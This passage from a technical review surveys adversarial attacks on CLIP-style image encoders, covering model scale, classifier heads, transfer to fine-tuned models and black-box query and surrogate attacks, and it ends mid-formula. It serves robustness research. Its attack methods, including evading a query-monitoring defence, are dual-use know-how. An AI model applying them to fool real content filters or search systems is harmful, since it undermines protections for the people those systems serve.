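*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) starts with a plain grey image and follows the gradient for 300 steps to raise its cosine similarity with a text such as "a photo of a sailing boat on a rough sea". The result is a picture that people can recognize when the method includes random noise, small shifts of the image and changes at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels. CLIP's gradients therefore contain information about what objects look like. But these changes are large and visible, so the experiment doesn't show that perturbations of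 1/255 use the same information.

One of Salvatore and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with this explanation. They included the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" as a control, and noise images reached a cosine of 0.6 with it too, with about the same participation ratio as for real scenes. No kind of photo corresponds to that prompt, so no hidden pattern should predict it. The attack might combine patterns that belong to other texts, but the encoder may also respond too strongly to many kinds of small change, whether or not they help it recognize anything.

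### The role of the early layers

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examines where in the image encoder robustness arises. It compares standard CLIP with two versions that other researchers had made more robust by adversarial fine-tuning. The encoders differed most at the start, where the first block of layers in the robust versions had little in common with any layer of the standard one.

The paper then replaces the standard encoder's blocks with those of a robust encoder, one after another starting with the first, and attacks each combination with AutoAttack at 4/255. On Caltech256, a set of object photos, most of the robustness came from the early blocks.

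New early layers help a lot even when the later layers and the prompts stay the same. This makes it less likely that the main cause lies in the final embedding space, where the prompts are close together and the modality gap appears. The result fits better with slopes that are too steep in the first layers, which turn many tiny pixel changes into a large change in the input to the rest of the encoder. Contrastive training may still play a role, because it shaped the early layers too.

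## Do larger models or more training data help?

Most of the attacks described so far target OpenAI's B/32, B/16 and L/14 encoders. Developers have since trained CLIP-style models with more parameters on billions of images. Larger models trained on more data are better at recognizing unusual photos, and larger models also cope better with visible changes such as masks, noise and new backgrounds. But gradient-based attacks still remove nearly all the accuracy of every undefended CLIP encoder in the studies below, including one with more than twice as many parameters as L/14.

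### Unusual photos and drawings

Researchers use "natural shift" to describe test images that differ from a model's usual images but were not altered to fool it. Several variants of ImageNet test how well models handle such images. For example, ImageNet-R contains paintings, embroidery and other artistic versions of ImageNet's objects, and ImageNet-A contains photos that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong.

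Cherti and colleagues trained OpenCLIP models of five sizes on 80 million, 400 million or about two billion image-text pairs. They also varied the length of training, from 3 to 34 billion pairs including repeats. Average accuracy on five natural-shift test sets rose as the model, the data and the length of training grew together. The team described the trend with a power law, where E is the error rate, C is the total computation used in training, and β and α are fitted constants:

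E = β · C^α

For OpenCLIP, α was −0.13 on the natural-shift sets, so ten times as much computation multiplies the error rate by 10^−0.13, or 0.74. On ordinary ImageNet photos α was −0.11, a factor of 0.78, so the error rate fell about as fast on unusual images as on ordinary ones.

More data alone doesn't always help. When Cherti and colleagues increased the training set from 400 million to two billion image-text pairs, the B/32 and B/16 models got no better, or got worse, in the two shorter training runs. They improved clearly only in the longest run.

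The source of the data seems to matter too. On the natural-shift sets, ten times the computation cuts the error rate by 42% for OpenAI's models (α = −0.24), compared with 26% for OpenCLIP's. Cherti and colleagues suspect the training data explains the difference, because the network designs are identical and the training recipes are similar. However, the estimate for OpenAI is based on only three models.

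Wang and colleagues analyzed data overlap and concluded that at least part of CLIP's success on these tests could come from having seen the test images, or very similar ones, during training. Cherti and colleagues searched the LAION collections for near-identical copies of their test images and found few or none, so such copies are unlikely to explain the trend for OpenCLIP.

### Masks, noise and new backgrounds

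Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The smallest training set had 1.2 million images and the largest 22 billion. The team changed ImageNet photos in six ways:

- Random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness.
- Semi-transparent patterns of circles, similar to those in some CAPTCHAs.
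- Semi-transparent grids of polygons.
- Cutting out the main object and placing it on a black or noisy background.
- Noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, at five strengths (a test set called ImageNet-C).
- Replacing photos with artistic versions of the same classes (ImageNet-R).

The paper calls all six "attacks", but none uses a model's gradients, and ImageNet-R is also one of the natural-shift sets that Cherti and colleagues used. Most of the changes are easy to see, but people can still recognize the objects. In a test with ten classes, six people scored above 93% even when a dense grid of hexagons covered the photos at half opacity. CLIP's B/16 fell from 99% to 69% with the same mask.

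Zimmerli and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after they are changed. ImageNet-R has no unaltered originals, so they estimated its rate by comparing accuracy on that set with accuracy on ordinary photos of the same classes. They then fitted a line to the average rate across the six types of change. The rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

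Each of these figures comes from a fit that ignores the other variable. Larger models usually get more training data (the correlation between the two was 0.59), so the first figure includes some of the benefit of model size. When the team fitted both variables together, the result was

attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters)

In the joint fit, training on ten times as many images lowers the success rate by only about half a point. Over the study's full range of training sets, from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the joint fit predicts a fall of 2 points, compared with 13 in the first fit. The effect of model size is nearly the same in both fits. The 36 models also differ in design and training method, so even the joint fit doesn't show how much a single model would gain from more data.

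Most of the CLIP models, especially B/32, did worse than the trend predicts for their amount of training data. Zimmerli and colleagues think the likely reason is the poor quality of image-text pairs from the web. At the same number of training images, the attack success rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models trained on web data than for models trained on other data. The largest version of DINOv2, a model that learns from images without captions, had the lowest rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million selected images. The largest SigLIP models came close with about 155 times as many images.

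Data quality may not be the whole reason. The CLIP models classified ImageNet photos zero-shot with one prompt per class, while most of the other models had learned the classes from ImageNet's labels. This difference could also make CLIP's answers easier to change.

Comparing CLIP models of the same size avoids some of these problems. The table shows attack success rates in percent for four L/14 models, where lower rates mean a more robust model. MetaCLIP selects web images by matching their texts against a list of concepts, DFN uses a trained network to filter out poor image-text pairs, and the EVA02 model here was trained on a combination of two open collections.

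| Change to the image | MetaCLIP, 400 million images | MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion | DFN, 2 billion | EVA02, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random hue | 16.1 | 14.5 | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| Object on black | 20.5 | 19.0 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| Circles, faintest | 23.2 | 18.8 | 15.0 | 11.6 |
| Circles, strongest | 83.0 | 77.3 | 87.7 | 69.8 |
| Dense hexagon grid | 69.0 | 72.7 | 79.0 | 62.2 |
| ImageNet-C, strongest | 51.6 | 45.5 | 41.6 | 29.6 |
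| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| Average of the six types | 27.1 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 18.5 |

The two MetaCLIP models give the clearest evidence about the amount of data because they share a design and a way of selecting images. The average success rate was 2.8 points lower for the model trained on about six times as many images. This is equivalent to 3.5 points for a tenfold increase, much closer to the separate fit for data than to the joint one. However, this is only one pair of models, and the one with more data did slightly worse on the hexagon grid. Zimmerli and colleagues report that more data almost always helped within a given CLIP design.

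Filtering training data can help with one image change and hurt with another. The DFN model handled faint circles better than either MetaCLIP model, but it did worst of the four when the circles were strongest. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that its filter may have removed photos of partly hidden objects. EVA02 had the lowest average by a wide margin, which they attribute to combining several sources of data. Its training recipe also differs from the others', so the data may not fully explain its advantage.

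### Small perturbations computed with gradients

A model that does well on unusual or visibly altered images may still be vulnerable to gradient-based attacks. Adversarial fine-tuning can even increase resistance to these attacks while reducing accuracy on unusual images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet-A, where it classified 34.2% of the photos correctly, fewer than standard CLIP did. SigLIP 2 did better than both on nearly all the paper's tests.

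*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* tested OpenAI's B/32 and L/14, which has nearly three times as many parameters, with the same attack (ten steps of PGD at 1/255) on the same 16 test sets. The table shows their accuracy in percent without any defence.

| Test sets | B/32, clean | B/32, attacked | L/14, clean | L/14, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects (6 sets) | 76.7 | 4.0 | 83.7 | 4.0 |
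| Fine-grained classes (4 sets) | 71.8 | 0.3 | 84.2 | 0.3 |
| Scenes and countries (2 sets) | 38.8 | 0.4 | 45.3 | 0.2 |
| Specialized images (4 sets) | 35.9 | 6.6 | 46.8 | 0.3 |
| All 16 sets | 60.5 | 3.3 | 69.8 | 1.7 |

L/14 was 9 points more accurate than B/32 on unmodified images, but the attack removed that advantage. Under attack, the two models were equally accurate on general objects and fine-grained classes.

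B/32 appears to do better on specialized images only because of PCAM, the two-class set of microscope images. Without PCAM, both encoders average about 1.8% accuracy under attack. On PCAM, B/32 kept 24.8% accuracy, compared with 0.2% for L/14. This gap probably reflects details of the test, such as the wording of the two prompts, because Xing and colleagues reduced B/32's accuracy on PCAM to almost zero using an attack with the same budget and number of steps.

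B/16 also doesn't fit a simple trend with size. It has about as many parameters as B/32, but in the same study it kept an average accuracy of only 1.0%, less than either B/32 or L/14. Much of the remaining accuracy comes from STL-10, a dataset with ten classes of everyday objects, where B/32 kept 12.3%, B/16 4.8% and L/14 14.1%.

Ten steps of PGD is a fairly weak attack, and larger encoders do no better against a stronger one. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) used the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, with a budget of 2/255, against OpenAI's L/14 and OpenCLIP's H/14 and g/14. H/14 has 986 million parameters in its two encoders, compared with 428 million for L/14, and g/14 is larger still. Both OpenCLIP models were trained on LAION's two billion image-text pairs.

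| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other sets, clean | 13 other sets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI L/14 | 76.4% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| OpenCLIP H/14 | 77.2% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 0.0% |
| OpenCLIP g/14 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 76.9% | 0.0% |

The other 13 datasets contributed 1,000 images each. Of these 13,000 attacked images, H/14 classified five correctly, g/14 three and L/14 none. All eight correct answers were on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The larger models and additional data weren't enough to withstand changes of 2/255.

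### Differences that accuracy near zero can hide

When two encoders both score zero, one of them may still be harder to fool. For each image x, let r(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the encoder give a wrong answer, with r(x) = 0 if the answer is already wrong. Under a perfect attack, robust accuracy is then

robust accuracy at budget ε = share of images with r(x) > ε

Suppose the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification is 0.1/255 for every image with one encoder and 0.5/255 with another. The second encoder can withstand perturbations five times as large, but both have zero accuracy when tested at 1/255. Measuring the smallest successful perturbation for each encoder reveals the difference.

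A smaller perturbation budget can also reveal a difference between models. In Gupta and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a ResNet50 trained on labels and one trained contrastively scored almost the same at 1/255, but differed by 17 points at 0.25/255.

Wang and colleagues' DeepFool results suggest that larger CLIP encoders may be slightly harder to fool. The median perturbation was 0.05/255 for ResNet50 and 0.13/255 for the much larger ResNet50x16. Some of that increase may come from the larger network making fewer mistakes on unmodified photos. Twelve steps of BIM at 8/255 still reduced both networks to zero accuracy. The larger network's gain on natural shifts was far more useful, with accuracy on ImageNet-A rising from 22.8% to 56.4%.

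The median and the accuracy at 1/255 can also rank encoders differently. B/16 had a slightly higher median than B/32 in Wang and colleagues' study but kept less accuracy at 1/255 in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*. This may be because the studies used different images and attacks. The two measures also describe different images, since the median shows how much change a typical image needs, while accuracy at 1/255 counts only the few images that are hardest to attack. Plotting accuracy against the budget, from zero to 1/255, would show both.

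The largest vision transformer Wang and colleagues tested was B/16, so their medians don't show whether L/14, H/14 or g/14 is harder to fool than the smaller encoders. A researcher could measure this with an existing attack by starting each image at a budget of 0.5/255, trying a smaller budget if the attack succeeds and a larger one if it fails, and repeating until the range is narrow. The program would have to pass fractional colour values to the model in 32-bit arithmetic.

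Even a severalfold improvement in robustness might make no practical difference. If a larger encoder raised the median perturbation needed to change the prediction from 0.2/255 to 0.6/255, most images would still be misclassified with a perturbation of 1/255, which an attacker can store in an ordinary image file.

### Data quality and image resolution

The gradient-based results don't separate the effect of training data from that of model size. H/14 and g/14 differ from OpenAI's L/14 in both, and all three score zero. The two MetaCLIP models would be a better test of training data because they have the same design, but one was trained on 400 million images and the other on 2.5 billion. Zimmerli and colleagues didn't test them with gradient-based attacks, which they leave for future work.

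Data could matter more in adversarial training, where the model learns from attacked images. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) trains a CLIP model this way on a large, diverse collection of images and reports much better robustness than from fine-tuning on ImageNet alone. This result doesn't show that training on more ordinary images would protect a model.

Higher resolution could make an encoder easier to attack. OpenAI released a version of L/14 that takes 336 by 336 pixel images instead of 224 by 224, which gives the attacker 2.25 times as many colour values to change. If the square-root rule for untrained networks from *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* held for the trained encoder, the sum of the slopes would be 1.5 times as large, and the attacker could close the same lead between two classes with a budget a third smaller. But training changes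 the slopes, and a sharper image might give the correct class a larger lead.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* compares L/14's gradients, but not its accuracy, at 224 and 336 pixels. It splits the gradient into low frequencies, which correspond to smooth changes across large areas of the image, and higher frequencies, which correspond to fine detail. Low frequencies carried 10.7% of the gradient's energy at 224 pixels and 5.2% at 336 pixels. Attacks are also most efficient when they change fine detail. An attack restricted to low frequencies needed a perturbation budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255.

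This doesn't establish that the high-resolution encoder is more fragile. A larger image has room for finer detail, so if the boundary between "low" and "high" stayed at the same number of waves per image, a smaller part of the image's frequencies would count as low. That alone could reduce the low-frequency share from 10.7% to about 4.8%. The energy shares also don't measure how steep the slopes are overall. A proper test would attack both versions of L/14 on the same photos and compare the smallest successful perturbations.

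### Newer encoders

None of these gradient-based studies reports accuracy under attack for SigLIP 2, for Meta's newer image-text models MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, or for bigG/14, the largest OpenCLIP encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a more robust text encoder for bigG/14, but did not adversarially train its image encoder because that would have taken too much computation.

SigLIP 2 does well on naturally difficult photos, and in Zimmerli and colleagues' tests its largest version was among the most resistant to visible changes. Neither result shows how it would respond to a perturbation of 1/255 computed with its own gradients. SigLIP 2 was also trained with a different loss than CLIP, so the failures of H/14 and g/14 are only indirect evidence about it. Those failures do show that a CLIP-style encoder with a billion parameters, two billion training pairs and 78% accuracy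 on ImageNet can still misclassify almost every image at 2/255.

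## Does it matter which classifier sits on top of the image encoder?

Someone with labelled images can replace CLIP's zero-shot classifier with a trained one. They keep the image encoder (the backbone) and train a new part (the head) to turn its output into class scores. A trained head can make an image somewhat harder to misclassify, but if the encoder's weights don't change, small perturbations still move the encoder's output just as far. Training the encoder as well can make it either more or less sensitive to perturbations.

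### Three classifiers on one backbone

The zero-shot head has one vector per class, the embedding of the class prompt. A linear probe replaces these with vectors learned from labelled images and leaves the encoder frozen. If f is the encoder's output for an image, the score of class k is

scoreₖ = wₖ · f + bₖ

Both the linear probe and the zero-shot head score class k as a weighted sum of the image embedding's entries, with weights wₖ, plus a constant bₖ. Training sets wₖ and bₖ in a linear probe, while the zero-shot head uses the embedding of the class's prompt as wₖ and sets bₖ to zero. The zero-shot head is therefore one of the linear probes that training could produce. Learned prompts like those of CLIP-Auto, which hardly changed CLIP's robustness, also give one vector per class.

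Full fine-tuning trains all the encoder's weights along with the head, which is usually still linear. One can also fine-tune the encoder and keep prompts as the head. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) does this with B/32, training it on one dataset and testing it zero-shot on 15 others.

### The distance to the boundary

An attack succeeds when it moves f across the boundary between the true class y and another class k. On that boundary the two classes have equal scores. Without constants, this means (w_y − wₖ) · f = 0, which describes a flat surface at right angles to w_y − wₖ. The shortest path from f to the boundary has length

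distance = (w_y − wₖ) · f / ‖w_y − wₖ‖

If the head has bias terms, the numerator also includes b_y − bₖ. For the dog photo and the zero-shot head, the fraction equals the distance of about 0.06 given earlier.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove that a linear head's prediction stays the same if the perturbation moves the encoder's output f by less than the distance to the nearest decision boundary. The prediction can also stay the same after a larger move, if f doesn't cross a boundary. They tested this with a linear probe for CIFAR-10 on an adversarially trained backbone. The probe classified 42.2% of images correctly under attack, but only 13.4% of images met the condition, and all of those kept their class.

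A probe can widen the margin only by changing the direction of w_y − wₖ or by shifting the boundary with its constants. Making every wₖ longer by the same factor doesn't widen it. Training on labelled photos helps with both changes. The difference between the prompts for "dog" and "cat" may not be the direction in which photos of dogs and cats differ most, so training can turn the boundary to separate the photos better.

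Suppose a probe raises the dog photo's distance from 0.06 to 0.2. If pixel changes move the embedding as easily in the new direction as in the old one, the attacker needs a perturbation 3.3 times as large. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the median perturbation that made zero-shot B/32 misclassify an image was 0.2/255. An image at that median would now require about 0.7/255, so a perturbation of 1/255 would still be enough.

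The gain could also be smaller. Ordinary training never includes attacked images, so it may produce a direction that separates clean photos well but is more sensitive to pixel changes.

The distance between embeddings also limits how wide the margins can get. If a boundary separates two images, their distances to it can't add up to more than the distance between their embeddings. Two embeddings of length one with a cosine of 0.7 are 0.77 apart, so at least one of them must be within 0.39 of any boundary between them. In the ImageBind experiment, a perturbation of 1/255 typically moved the embedding by at least 0.5. That movement was toward a chosen prompt and may not be possible in every direction, but it shows that a perturbation this small could cross even a well-placed boundary.

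Nern and colleagues also recommend penalizing large weights in the head. For the CIFAR-10 probe, this reduced the rise in cross-entropy under attack from 0.74 to 0.46. But a smaller rise in loss doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. For example, halving all the weights and constants makes the head less confident and usually shrinks the rise without changing any image's predicted class.

### Heads on a frozen encoder

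A well-matched experiment would attack a zero-shot head, a linear probe and a fully fine-tuned network, all built on the same CLIP encoder, with the same images and budget. None of the studies here does this, and the closest compare only some of these classifiers or use other backbones.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) attacked frozen encoders with the cosine form of the label-free objective, which requires no knowledge of the classifier. With a budget of 16/255 and access to the weights, the attack reduced zero-shot accuracy on Oxford Pets to 1.7% for OpenAI's B/32 and 7.0% for L/14.

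They then tested two trained heads on the same dataset: a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares an image with labelled examples and isn't linear in the embedding. The backbones were the large versions of DINOv2 and SWAG, another publicly available image model. The attacker computed each perturbation on one or more other encoders.

| Backbone under attack | Encoders used to compute the attack | Linear probe accuracy | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
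|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Two CLIP encoders | 38.1% | 41.0% |
| DINOv2 | A smaller DINOv2 | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| SWAG | Two CLIP encoders | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| SWAG | A smaller SWAG | 10.6% | 11.1% |

The choice of head made little difference. The two heads were within 3 points of each other in all ten of the study's comparisons, while accuracy ranged from 2.5% to about 72% depending on the backbone and the attack. Inkawhich and colleagues also put both heads on a CLIP L/14 trained on LAION data. These classifiers rated attacked photos of pets as almost as unfamiliar as images from unrelated datasets.

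These results show that replacing the zero-shot head doesn't protect a frozen encoder against a large perturbation. But 16/255 is many times what CLIP can withstand, so a linear probe might still need a slightly larger perturbation than the zero-shot head. To measure any difference, a researcher would have to attack both heads directly and find the smallest successful perturbation for each.

### Fine-tuning the encoder

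Nern and colleagues compared linear probes with full fine-tuning on two backbones that had already been adversarially trained, one on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet. Neither backbone was CLIP. The table shows accuracy in percent on three new tasks. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing, and Intel Image contains photos of scenes.

| Backbone and new task | Probe, clean | Probe, attacked | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, attacked |
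|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 70.9 | 42.2 | 94.2 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 | 56.2 | 95.1 | 40.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Intel Image | 78.5 | 56.8 | 90.1 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.4 | 15.8 | 98.6 | 38.4 |
| ImageNet, Fashion-MNIST | 87.2 | 0.0 | 95.7 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet, Intel Image | 91.2 | 85.3 | 93.9 | 85.8 |

Fine-tuning always raised clean accuracy, but its effect on robustness depended on the backbone. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, fine-tuning for CIFAR-10 removed most of the robustness that the probe had kept, and an attack could move the embedding about nine times as far. With the ImageNet backbone, Fashion-MNIST images were so unlike the original training images that the frozen encoder was extremely sensitive to changes in them. Fine-tuning cut the embedding's movement to about a sixth of what it had been, and robust accuracy rose from zero to 63.5%.

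*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) found that a linear probe can preserve the robustness of an already robust image encoder. On Caltech256, linear probing was much more robust than the other tuning methods and about as accurate on clean images. This doesn't help the original CLIP, which has almost no robustness.

CLIP's image encoder is closer to the ordinary vision transformer in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025), a ViT-B trained on labelled ImageNet photos without adversarial training. The team fine-tuned it on five datasets with seven methods and repeatedly attacked it during fine-tuning, using 15 steps of PGD at 1/255.

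On Caltech256, full fine-tuning and several lighter methods showed the same pattern. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% after roughly 400 training steps, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Stopping training early may therefore produce a more robust model with somewhat lower clean accuracy.

The team compared the methods by plotting clean accuracy against robust accuracy throughout training and measuring the area under the curve formed by the best combinations. A larger area means a better balance between the two. Three methods in the table change only a small part of the network. BitFit trains the constants added within each layer, LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the attention layers, and Compacter inserts small new modules.

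| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | Bird species | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

On every dataset, the linear probe did slightly worse than full fine-tuning, and BitFit did better than both. However, these areas describe the best points reached during training, so they don't measure the robustness of the finished models. None of these experiments covers the few-shot adapters that people train on top of CLIP with a handful of images per class.

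Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggest that robustness falls late in training because the network starts to rely on fragile features that predict the new classes. They argue for this using a simplified linear classifier with d weak features, where fine-tuning raises the weights of k of them. They calculate that each feature needs a strength of at least 2.33/√(k + d) to reach 99% accuracy, so tuning more weights lets the classifier use weaker features. The formula fails when k equals d. Fine-tuning then doubles every weight, which changes no prediction, so the required strength should stay at 2.33/√d. Their explanation may still be right, but this calculation doesn't support it.

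Fine-tuned networks can also inherit a backbone's vulnerability to attack. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) found that fine-tuned networks were more sensitive to attack than networks trained only on the new task, whether fine-tuning had updated all of their layers or only some.

### Attacking a fine-tuned model through its public backbone

If a company fine-tunes CLIP and keeps the new weights secret, an attacker can still download the original model and craft images that fool it. Those images might also fool the private model.

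Research on older convolutional networks suggests that an attack on an image encoder can carry over to models built on it. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) found that adversarial images transfer better between a network and its fine-tuned version than between two independently trained networks. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) studies the same threat for vision transformers. The attacker has the public backbone and the image they want to alter, but doesn't know the fine-tuned weights or the final model's design.

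Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, assume that the attacker knows even less. Their attacker doesn't know the new task or have any of its images, and computes a single pattern to add to every image. The budget is 0.05 of the pixel range, or about 13/255. The attack, called L4A, uses ImageNet photos to find a pattern δ that makes the backbone's first layer respond as strongly as possible:

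maximise the average of ‖f₁(x + δ)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.05

Here f₁ is the output of the first layer. The strongest version also computes the pattern on images of random noise, so that the pattern depends less on the colours and contrast of ImageNet photos.

Ban and Dong tested the patterns on models fine-tuned for ten datasets, including cars, pets, food and textures. The table shows the average error rate in percent. SimCLRv2 is a contrastive method that learns from images alone, and MAE trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images. A dash marks a figure that Ban and Dong don't report.

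| Backbone | No attack | Best earlier method | L4A, strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101, SimCLRv2 | 12.7 | 59.3 | 72.2 |
| ResNet50, SimCLRv2 | 13.6 | 69.3 | 77.8 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 12.3 | 77.7 | 95.3 |
| ResNet50, CLIP | – | 89.1 | 93.6 |

The direction of the changes matters more than their size. Adding 0.05 to every colour value, which brightens the image, left the error rate of the first three models at about 13%. The CLIP result is harder to interpret because the error rate includes images that the fine-tuned models would have misclassified anyway. Earlier methods also did nearly as well against CLIP, so the CLIP result is weaker evidence for targeting the first layer.

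The figures may be slightly higher than a real attacker could achieve, because Ban and Dong evaluated each pattern at four points during its computation and reported the best result. An attacker without access to the fine-tuned model couldn't tell which of the four was best.

### Why early layers carry the attack over

Ban and Dong measured how much each layer's weights changed during fine-tuning and found that later layers changed more. Their explanation is that early layers detect edges and textures, which are useful for almost any set of images. Later layers combine these into more specific patterns, and a new task needs different combinations. A network that has learned to recognize many kinds of object can keep its edge detectors when it learns to tell car models apart.

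Ban and Dong's measure adds up the changes over all the weights in a layer, so a layer with more weights can score higher even if each weight changes by the same amount. This may exaggerate the trend in ResNets, whose later layers are larger. But they also report the trend in vision transformers, whose blocks are all the same size.

An attack on the backbone's final output depends on how the late layers respond, which fine-tuning may change. An attack on the first layer disturbs features that fine-tuning leaves nearly unchanged, and the error spreads through the later layers.

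On a SimCLRv2 ResNet50, an older method that uses the backbone's class predictions caused an error rate of 95% on ImageNet, but only 55% on average after the model was fine-tuned for other tasks. A basic version of L4A caused 46% on ImageNet and 71% after fine-tuning. The attack that causes the most errors on the public model is therefore not always the most effective against its fine-tuned versions.

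This also fits the finding in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* that most of the robustness of adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders came from their early blocks. If ordinary fine-tuning barely changes those blocks, a main source of CLIP's fragility remains.

The tuning method can also affect how well an attack transfers to other models. *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification* (2024) used images made to fool a model with one kind of adapter, a small module inserted into the network. A model with another kind of adapter classified 40.7% of them correctly on average, compared with 49.1% for a model tuned with LoRA. Models that adapt the backbone in similar ways seem to share more weaknesses.

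### From CLIP to an object detector

An attack on CLIP's final output can transfer poorly to a very different task. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well attacks transfer between OpenAI's CLIP and DenseCLIP, an object detector fine-tuned from it. Both models used a ResNet50, and the attacks had a budget of 8/255. The detection score measures how well DenseCLIP finds and names objects, and the retrieval score is the percentage of images for which CLIP ranks a correct caption first.

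| Model used to compute the attack | DenseCLIP detection score | CLIP retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.0 | 46.2 |
| CLIP | 20.3 | 0.1 |
| DenseCLIP | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| Both at the same time | 0.0 | 39.1 |
| DenseCLIP, then CLIP | 5.1 | 0.2 |

Each attack destroyed the performance of the model it was computed on but had little effect on the other. The attack computed on CLIP lowered the detection score by about 15%, and the one computed on DenseCLIP lowered the retrieval score by 9%. This conflicts with the claim in the paper's abstract that attacks computed on tasks such as detection often transfer better.

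The last row shows the method that Liu and colleagues propose. It uses a perturbation budget of 6/255 to attack DenseCLIP and then 2/255 to attack CLIP, which avoids a conflict between the two models' gradients. The attack works against both models, but it requires the weights of both, so it doesn't help an attacker who has only the public backbone.

The weak transfer to DenseCLIP is compatible with Ban and Dong's results, because detection requires finding objects as well as naming them, and the attack on CLIP targeted its final output instead of its first layer. If late layers change most in fine-tuning, attacks on the final output should transfer less well. Testing this would require attacking CLIP's early layers and its final output at the same budget, then measuring both attacks on the same fine-tuned classifiers. A budget of 1/255 or 2/255 would also show whether the perturbations that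 defeat zero-shot CLIP are large enough to fool a model fine-tuned from it.

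## Can CLIP be attacked without access to its weights?

An attacker who wants to fool an image search engine or a content filter may not know which encoder it uses, and may only be able to upload images and see the results. Such a black-box attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights they do have, and hope that it also fools the target. Or they can send the target many slightly different images and use its outputs to work out which changes help. Both methods can work against CLIP, but they usually need a larger perturbation than a white-box attack.

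### Estimating gradients from queries

If the system returns a score for each class, the attacker can calculate the loss L for any image they send, but not its gradient. Testing the colour values one at a time would take more than 150,000 queries for a single step. Two methods called NES and SPSA instead change all the colour values at once, in n random directions uᵢ, and compare the loss on either side of the image:

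estimated ∇L = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)) / 2σ ] · uᵢ

Here σ is a small step, and the term in each square bracket is the slope of the loss in one direction. Directions that raise the loss get a positive weight and directions that lower it get a negative one, so the sum leans toward the true gradient. With 100 directions, which take 200 queries, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.03 for a standard CLIP input, but that is roughly ten times the value for a single random direction. The attacker takes a step using the estimate, then repeats the process from the new image.

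Square Attack, the random-search attack in AutoAttack, also needs only these scores. According to *RobustBlack* (2024), it was 1.8 to 3 times as query-efficient as earlier methods on ImageNet, but random search may be inefficient for targeted attacks.

Some systems return only the winning label. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, explain how an attack called RayS copes with this. It looks for a pattern d that assigns +1 or −1 to every colour value:

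1. Start with +1 everywhere, and find the smallest r for which x + r·d gets a different label.
2. Flip all the signs in one half of the pattern. Keep the flip if the label now changes at a smaller r.
3. Do the same with the other half, then with quarters, eighths and so on.

Flipping large blocks saves queries because neighbouring pixels often have slopes with the same sign. Liu, Zhang and colleagues improve on this by starting from a pattern based on the image's mix of coarse and fine detail. They report that their attack succeeds more often than earlier label-only attacks on several kinds of model, including CLIP, especially with few queries. They cite earlier experiments in which getting the signs right for only the top 20–30% of slopes gave success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

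Sending a system hundreds of near-identical images may look suspicious. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), which uses many surrogate CLIP models to build universal perturbations, describes surrogates as more practical for this reason. But monitoring doesn't always work. Blacklight, a defence that tries to recognize attacks from their queries, detected none of the attacks by Liu, Zhang and colleagues.

### Making an image that fools an unseen model

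A surrogate provides exact gradients, but for the wrong model. Some of the changes that help on the surrogate will work against the attacker on the target. If the target's slopes stay constant, its lead for the correct class falls by about

ε · (A − D)

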